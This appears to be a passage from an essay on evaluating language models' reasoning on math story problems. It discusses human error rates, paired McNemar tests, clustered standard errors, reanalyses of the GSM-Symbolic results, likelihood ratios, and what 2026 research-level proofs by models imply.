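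Jarosz and Jaeger failed to reproduce the finding in 2019, though they did find more errors on division problems when the character put something down, wording that often goes with subtraction. Researchers at Carleton University then gave similar problems to undergraduates and found neither effect in the 205 whose results they analyzed. If replacing "picked up" with "put down" in an irrelevant sentence changed a model's accuracy by 10 points, it would be hard to justify the change by saying that the wording also affects people.

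The same students got 7.2% of the multiplication problems and 10.9% of the division problems wrong, although the arithmetic was no harder than 56 ÷ 7 and they could use pencil and paper. The researchers excluded 40 participants who solved fewer than half the problems, and including them would have raised both error rates. A model that makes mistakes on 7% of simple stories is therefore no worse than these students, and few people would conclude that the students can't follow a story about an elevator.

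Every story in the Carleton comparison contained an irrelevant detail, so the results don't show how much adding one hurts human performance. Measuring this would require giving people the same original and edited versions that the models received, under comparable conditions.

### A paired test

Suppose a model attempts 400 story problems and an edited version of each. These are invented numbers:

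| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 340 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 |

The model solves 370 originals (92.5%) and 350 edited versions (87.5%), a drop of 5 points. The 340 pairs it got right both times and the 20 it got wrong both times contain no information about whether the edit helped or hurt. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the other 40:

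```
(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10
```

If the edit made no difference, a pair with only one right answer would be equally likely to have it on the original problem or the edited one. A statistic of 10 or more would then occur about once in 600 experiments, so chance is a poor explanation for this drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.9 to 8.1 points.

The calculation needs to include the 10 problems that the model solved only after the edit. Looking only at the 370 solved originals would show that the edit "broke" 30 of them, or 8%, but would miss these improvements. If the edit had also led the model to solve 30 problems it had previously failed, the same 8% would be no evidence of harm.

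Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because some problems are hard in both versions. Treating the results as two unrelated sets of 400 would widen the interval to between 0.9 and 9.1 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing when two models answer the same questions, and gives the formula

```
SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)
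```

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. The formula also applies to one model tested on two versions of a problem. The more strongly the two sets of results are correlated, the more the last term subtracts. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.47.

Some of the 40 changed answers would probably have changed without any edit, because models usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analyzing such tests, a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running the original problems twice directly measures how often answers change without an edit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, comparing two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise.

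### Why variants of one template are not independent

McNemar's test assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. Suppose instead that they come from 40 templates, each filled in with 10 sets of names and numbers. In the worst case, all 30 losses come from three templates and all 10 gains come from one. The edit then hurt the model on three stories and helped on one. Counting each template once, the statistic is

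```
(3 − 1)² / (3 + 1) = 1
```

which is no evidence of anything. One of the three templates might contain a confusing sentence, and using it with ten different names would produce ten copies of the same mistake.

Real results usually lie between these extremes. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations from the average within each template before squaring them:

```
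SE = (1/n) × √( sum over templates of (sum of deviations in the template)² )
```

If a model tends to get variants of the same template right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of canceling. In the worst case above, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 4.9 points, and the confidence interval for the 5-point drop runs from about −5 to 15 points.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on real tests with models from Anthropic. On MGSM, which has 250 grade-school math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was 3 times the ordinary one. Writing more variants of the same 40 templates therefore has limited value, and adding 40 new templates would do much more to show whether the drop is general.

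### The GSM-Symbolic scores reconsidered

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the lower, varying scores on their 50 versions of a 100-question test as a sign that models can't reason. In the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova and colleagues asked how much chance and arithmetic could explain the lower scores and the variation.

They began with the variation. If a model has an 82% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

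```
√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.038
```

or about 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 17 points. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, and its scores differed by about 15. The variation would be surprising only if a model that solved a question once should always solve it with other numbers, and that would require it never to make an arithmetic mistake. Variation also grows automatically as accuracy falls toward 50%, so the wider spread on harder questions isn't a separate sign of pattern matching.

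In their reanalysis, Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether the drop in the average score was statistically significant. Individually, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. When they compared seven models from different families, choosing the largest recent one from each, the decline was just significant (p = 0.047). When they used the smallest ones instead, it was not significant (p = 0.078). They concluded that there was some weak evidence of a general decline.

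A model's ability may have changed even if the difference in its scores isn't statistically significant. The original test had only 100 questions, so a score of 88% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Pairing each new question with its original would have made the comparison more sensitive, but Ivanova and colleagues couldn't do this because Mirzadeh and colleagues had published only averages.

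Długosz and colleagues avoided this problem by running 20 of the models again and analyzing every answer. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, then estimates whether the new versions are harder than the original. They resampled whole templates 2,000 times to allow for clustering. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, including Phi-3.5-mini, which hadn't reached significance in the earlier reanalysis.

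Both teams also found that the new questions had larger numbers. The example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print allows only totals from 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original question, which has 62 toys. Yet the team described checking that original values met each template's conditions. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition and used this to predict their success on the template's three calculations. By this estimate, larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9, but would lower Llama 3 8B Instruct's by only 0.8.

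One template proves little about the other 99, but Długosz and colleagues found the shift across the whole dataset. They measured the size of a question's numbers by adding their base-10 logarithms:

```
12, 5 and 4:       log(12 × 5 × 4)      ≈ 2.4
120, 50 and 40:    log(120 × 50 × 40)   ≈ 5.4
```

After adjusting for this factor, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. Those four may still have changed, since adding a factor to an analysis can make an effect harder to detect. The original finding is now reduced to a small average decline in old models, and part of that decline is due to arithmetic.

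The reanalysis gave a different result for GSM-NoOp. All 25 models did significantly worse with the added clauses, so chance can't explain the drop. The dispute about GSM-NoOp is over what those clauses mean.

### How much a drop should change one's mind

A significance test helps to decide whether a drop is real. To decide what a real drop means, one has to compare how likely it would be under each hypothesis:

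```
likelihood ratio = P(drop | pattern matching) / P(drop | tracking)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that a model that matches patterns would show a drop in accuracy with probability 0.9, and that a model that tracks quantities would show one with probability 0.3, because of harder arithmetic, a misread answer or an ambiguous clause. A drop is then 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 times as likely if the model matches patterns. If controls remove most of the other causes and cut the 0.3 to 0.05, a drop is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely, although the drop itself may be the same size.

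Someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely would be 75% confident in pattern matching after the uncontrolled result and 95% confident after the controlled one. Someone who started out 10% confident in pattern matching would reach 25% and 67%. People with different starting points can thus reasonably disagree about the same experiment, but good controls bring their estimates closer together.

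Controls also make the absence of a drop stronger evidence for tracking. The ratio in favor of tracking is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 without controls and 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5 with them.

The 0.9 is harder to defend than it looks, because "pattern matching" covers many methods. A model that had learned a pattern for questions about the receiver might have only a 0.4 probability of dropping, which would make the controlled ratio 8. A control can also lower that probability by accident. If an auditor removes every tempting clause from a set of distractions, even a crude pattern matcher may do well on the rest.

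Several weak results don't necessarily add up to strong evidence. Three independent drops in accuracy, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27. But if all three occurred because the new numbers were bigger, together they would be little stronger as evidence than one drop alone.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired person who loses the thread of a sentence still knows the language. Similarly, a model might have a working method for tracking quantities but fail to use it because it ran out of tokens or had to answer without writing anything. Such a model may need little more than a larger token allowance, as with OpenAI's o1 on MathGAP's deep nonlinear problems.

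Długosz and colleagues changed the prompt to try to identify which limitation affected each of their eight models. Phi-2's drop persisted when the worked examples were reworded but disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests a weakness in calculation. Gemma 2B's drop also persisted with reworded examples, but it disappeared when the examples listed the given quantities under a heading before the solution. The researchers suggest that this model has trouble attaching values to the right objects, which would be a weakness in tracking itself, and that writing the values down helps. They found no explanation for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B except patterns learned in training.

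These diagnoses are guesses, as the researchers say, and the statistics behind them are weak. An effect can be significant with one prompt but not with another even if it is almost the same size in both. A prompt that helps one model can also stop another from answering, as when the new formats made Llama 3 8B leave many answers empty.

The distinction between ability and performance can become an excuse, because researchers can blame any failure on performance. To prevent this, they should say beforehand what help would reveal the hidden ability, such as a longer output limit or a calculator, and then provide it. If accuracy doesn't recover, the lack of that help doesn't explain the failure. The help must not track the quantities for the model. A model that lists Ana's 12 shells and Ben's 17 has tracked them itself, but if the researcher supplies the list, the model may only have to subtract.

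Any finite set of correct answers is consistent with more than one method. For example, asking about Ana rules out the cue rule but not a more specific rule for receivers. Even a perfect score on every possible question would not establish whether the model updates Ben's total as it reads or collects the 12, 5 and 4 at the end. A high score is therefore informative to the extent that specific rival methods would have failed the same test.

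### Do "pattern matching" and "reasoning" exclude each other?

Mirzadeh and colleagues treat tracking quantities and pattern matching as alternatives. The best argument for doing so is that the two processes depend on different things. The rule for transfers holds for any giver, receiver, object and amount, so a solver that applies it should do no worse when the objects are strange. A solver that relies on resemblance to familiar problems may do worse, and its correct answers to those problems don't show that it can solve unfamiliar ones.

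Chung and Toshniwal's experiment offers some evidence that models rely on more than mathematical structure. Their model scored 66.4% on GSM8K when it learned equations with descriptive names, and 52.5% when it learned equations with the same structure but labels like v0 and v1. Changing the names should not affect a process that depends only on structure. However, the labels also add some work, since the model has to keep track of what each one stands for.

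Tracking quantities and pattern matching may not be opposites, because applying a rule involves recognizing where it applies. Before subtracting 4 from Ben's total, a solver has to recognize "Ben gives Ana 4 shells" as a transfer with Ben as the giver. Recognizing a general form in a particular sentence is pattern matching, and people do it too. Learned patterns can also be quite abstract. For example, the representation of subtraction that Cheng and colleagues moved from one problem to another wasn't tied to particular numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue from GSM1k that a model can have partly memorized a test and still be able to solve new problems.

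The second argument is more convincing. A solver can reason by matching patterns if the patterns capture the relations that determine the answer and the solver can combine them correctly. The original dispute is still meaningful, because a pattern based on the word "gives" and one based on who gives what to whom lead to different answers about Ana, and researchers can test which one a model uses. To test whether a model is "really reasoning", they would first have to specify what it would do differently if it weren't.

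### What research-level proofs imply

By the summer of 2026, language models were solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. A few days before Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The solutions included the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settled one of the most important questions in group theory, and a proof about the growth of Ramsey numbers that Gowers, a leading mathematician, hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

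An open problem is the strictest possible version of the GSM1k control, because no solution existed for a model to memorize. These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training text. They also make it very hard to maintain that the models that produced them cannot keep track of objects and relations, because a long argument fails if it confuses two of its objects, much as a solution to the shell problem fails if it confuses Ana with Ben.

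Proofs that language models produced in 2026 are much weaker evidence about the older and smaller models tested in most story-problem experiments. They are no reason to reinterpret the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which may have used an entirely different method.

For the strongest models, too, proving theorems is incomplete evidence of how they handle story problems. Gowers observed in early August 2026 that models' mathematical abilities were still uneven. If they had been better than people at everything, he reasoned, their speed would have produced a flood of results. He expected this picture to change quickly. A story may also leave the reader to infer facts, such as that Zack owned marbles before he gave them away, while a mathematical problem states its assumptions. The model that solved a famous problem in May did so in one shot, according to Quanta Magazine, but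 in general a system can fail many times before it finds a proof, as long as someone can check the result, whereas a person who asks a story problem usually sees one answer.

Having an ability doesn't mean using it every time. Adults who can follow a story sometimes just calculate with the numbers in it, because that usually works on ordinary school problems. A model that can construct a non-sofic group could take the same shortcut on the problem about Ana and Ben, and it would get the right answer whenever the question was about Ben.
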